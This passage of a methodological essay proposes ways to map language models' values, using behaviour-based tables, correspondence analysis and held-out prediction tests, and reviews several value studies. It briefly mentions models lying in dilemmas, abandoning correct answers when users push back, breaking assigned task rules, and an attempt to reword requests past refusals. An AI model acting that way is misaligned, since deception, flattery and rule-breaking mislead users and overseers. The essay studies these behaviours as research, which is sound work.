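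*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), however, found that many of the priorities it inferred from models' choices in dilemmas predicted risky behaviour, both in the study's own dilemmas and on HarmBench, a separate safety benchmark. Dilemmas may reveal more than ratings, because a model can rate every value highly but has to choose between values in a dilemma. Barmettler's comparison is a reason for caution, since eight models' positions on a Swiss political questionnaire didn't predict their votes on real referendums.

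### Building the table from behaviour

An analyst can avoid self-description by filling the table with what models do. Advice scenarios fit an indicator matrix directly, with each scenario as a question whose categories are the two actions and "no recommendation". Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, but for a map it would be better to omit that instruction so that models can decline.

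The main difficulty is that models give similar advice. Even in scenarios where people split evenly between the two actions, ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. Such scenarios would barely separate the models, so a pilot is needed to find scenarios where they disagree.

Open-ended replies can instead fill a table of counts for simple correspondence analysis, with models as rows and the values they express as columns.

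Huang and colleagues provide a good starting list of columns. They had Claude identify the values in its own replies in 308,210 conversations on subjective matters, sampled from one week in February 2025. They then grouped the 3,307 values into 266 clusters, the clusters into 26 categories, and the categories into five broader groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. The 26 categories are the most practical level for a map, because three quarters of the individual values appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The list covers only one developer's models. A value that Claude never expresses has no column, so the analyst should add categories when other developers' models express values that don't fit the existing ones.

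Counts from real conversations are hard to compare across models because people use different models for different tasks, so a map of the overall counts would partly show what users had asked for. Huang and colleagues found "helpfulness" in 24.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 10.5% of those with Claude 3 Opus, which people used heavily for academic papers and fiction. For software development alone, the order reversed, with 17.5% for Opus and 9.0% for a sample that was mostly 3.5 Sonnet.

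Giving every model the same requests solves this. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 requests, each of which forces a trade-off between two values from Huang and colleagues' list. They gave these requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and selected 43,960 on which the models disagreed strongly. Claude 4 Opus then listed the values that set each model's reply apart from the others, and the researchers sorted these values into the 26 categories. This gives a 12-by-26 table of counts for correspondence analysis.

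Models from the same developer had similar counts for many values. Ethical responsibility was more common in Claude models, efficiency in OpenAI's models, and emotional depth in Gemini and Grok. "Business effectiveness" did not divide the models by developer, even though some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. An axis based on that category would add information beyond the developer's name.

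This table exaggerates the differences between models, because it uses only requests that divided them and only the values that distinguished their replies. The evidence for clustering by developer also comes almost entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which contributed five models each, while Google and xAI contributed one each. A new study should use these rules:

- Draw the requests at random from the full set and count every value, not just distinctive ones.
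- Count a value at most once per reply, which limits the effect of long replies.
- Use extractors from at least two developers, since a model may be quicker to notice the values its own developer emphasizes.
- Record separately the values in text that the user ordered. Huang and colleagues give the example of a prayer, which expresses religious devotion because the user asked for a prayer.

To test the map's stability, the analyst should resample whole requests, because several values can come from one reply. A chi-square test that treats those values as independent would overstate the certainty of small differences. Drawing a request twice adds its counts twice, but doesn't create the artificial axes that repeated questions create in multiple correspondence analysis.

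### Lexical and forced-choice measures

The lexical approach in psychology assumes that languages have words for the important differences between people. Researchers traditionally collected these words from dictionaries. Ye and colleagues, in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, collected them from text written by language models. One model breaks the text into short statements that express a value, and a second names the value behind each statement. Software then removes near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent term. A third model measures how strongly each respondent's free-form replies support or oppose the remaining values, and PCA of those scores gives the five factors described earlier.

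This avoids asking models to rate themselves, but the 693 respondents were 33 models, each answering under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values. The factors therefore partly reflect how models change under instruction. A map of the models themselves should use only replies given without such prompts, which would leave 33 rows.

Ye and colleagues also used their factors to predict which of two models was safer. The predictions were right 87% of the time, versus 81% using Schwartz's four broad groups of values and 74% using his ten basic values. These margins are small compared with the reported spreads of 9 to 16 points. The value scores and the safety scores came from the same benchmark, so the test doesn't show that the factors predict behaviour in new situations.

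The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), uses forced choices between pairs of people, companies or countries. One of its questions is "Which of these two people do you trust more to do the right thing?" The dashboard shows each of six AI models every pair in both orders, and the model gives a brief reason and picks one. A Bradley–Terry model then uses the picks to give each person, company or country a strength, which sets its rank. The difference between two strengths predicts which of the two the AI model will pick. The dashboard drops refusals.

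These rankings record stated preferences, so they don't show whether a model that distrusts a company also gives worse help to that company's employees. They are also poorly suited to a map, because six models allow at most five axes and the questions overlap heavily, with each name appearing in many pairs. With one reply per order, a weak preference is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Predicting held-out choices

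A map is a useful guide to behaviour if a model's position on it helps predict choices that the analyst did not use to draw the map. In the Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim ran a similar test on the data from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. Tim ranked each model's values using 90% of the requests, then predicted which of two values would prevail in the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing.

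The post does not compare this with a prediction from other models' rankings. Most models probably rank "manipulation" below "honesty", so an average ranking might do nearly as well. In longer conversations about 20 pairs of values, the rankings predicted the differences between some models but not between others. Tim also rephrased borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values, but this generally did not make refusals less likely. Refusals may follow separate rules, so a test should score them separately from other choices.

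Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show how much a baseline can change the conclusion. They asked models to predict how their own behaviour would vary across situations, such as in which academic subjects they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). The average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53.

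Those correlations compare situations within one model, while a map compares models, but the same problem arises. A map can help only with behaviour that differs between models, and some behaviour hardly does. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a behaviour is specific to the model. They put the share at about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard, and about 97% for breaking the rules of an assigned task.

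For the first study proposed above, the test could work like this:

1. Write 60 advice scenarios, ten for each of the six themes, and use a pilot to choose ones that divide the models. Collect five free-form replies per scenario from each of the 60 models, which takes 18,000 requests. Have a model classify the recommended actions and people check a sample.
2. Leave out one model and compute the map from the other 59 models' questionnaire answers. Add the missing model as a supplementary point.
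3. For each scenario, measure how far every model's choices depart from the average of those 59, so that the map gets no credit for what all models share.
4. Predict the missing model's departures from its position, by a regression fitted to the other models. Then predict them from the average departures of its developer's other models, from those of its family, and from position and family together.
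5. Repeat this for every model and compare the squared errors.

The comparison with family matters because a seemingly strong result can be redundant. Suppose a model's position on the map correlates at 0.6 with the advice it gives, and so explains 36% of the variance in advice. If half of the total variance lies between families of five models, the average of a model's four relatives explains 40%, once the analyst shrinks it suitably towards the overall average. Knowing only the base model would then give slightly better predictions than knowing the position on the map.

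A model's position on the map can still help predict its choices beyond what its family predicts. To check this, the analyst can subtract each family's average from both the positions and the choices, then correlate what remains. With 60 models in 12 families, a correlation above about 0.28 would be statistically significant. Leaving out whole families tests whether the map works for a new developer with no models in the table. The map's predictions then only have to be more accurate than the overall average, but there are just 12 families to test them on.

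If a model's position on the map predicts its behaviour no better than its family does, the map should be labelled something like "stated values", and a map built from behaviour is the better choice for predicting conduct. The behaviour map needs the same test, on requests not used to build it. It should have an advantage because its positions and the choices it predicts both come from free-form replies, but models with similar counts of expressed values could still choose differently in a particular situation.
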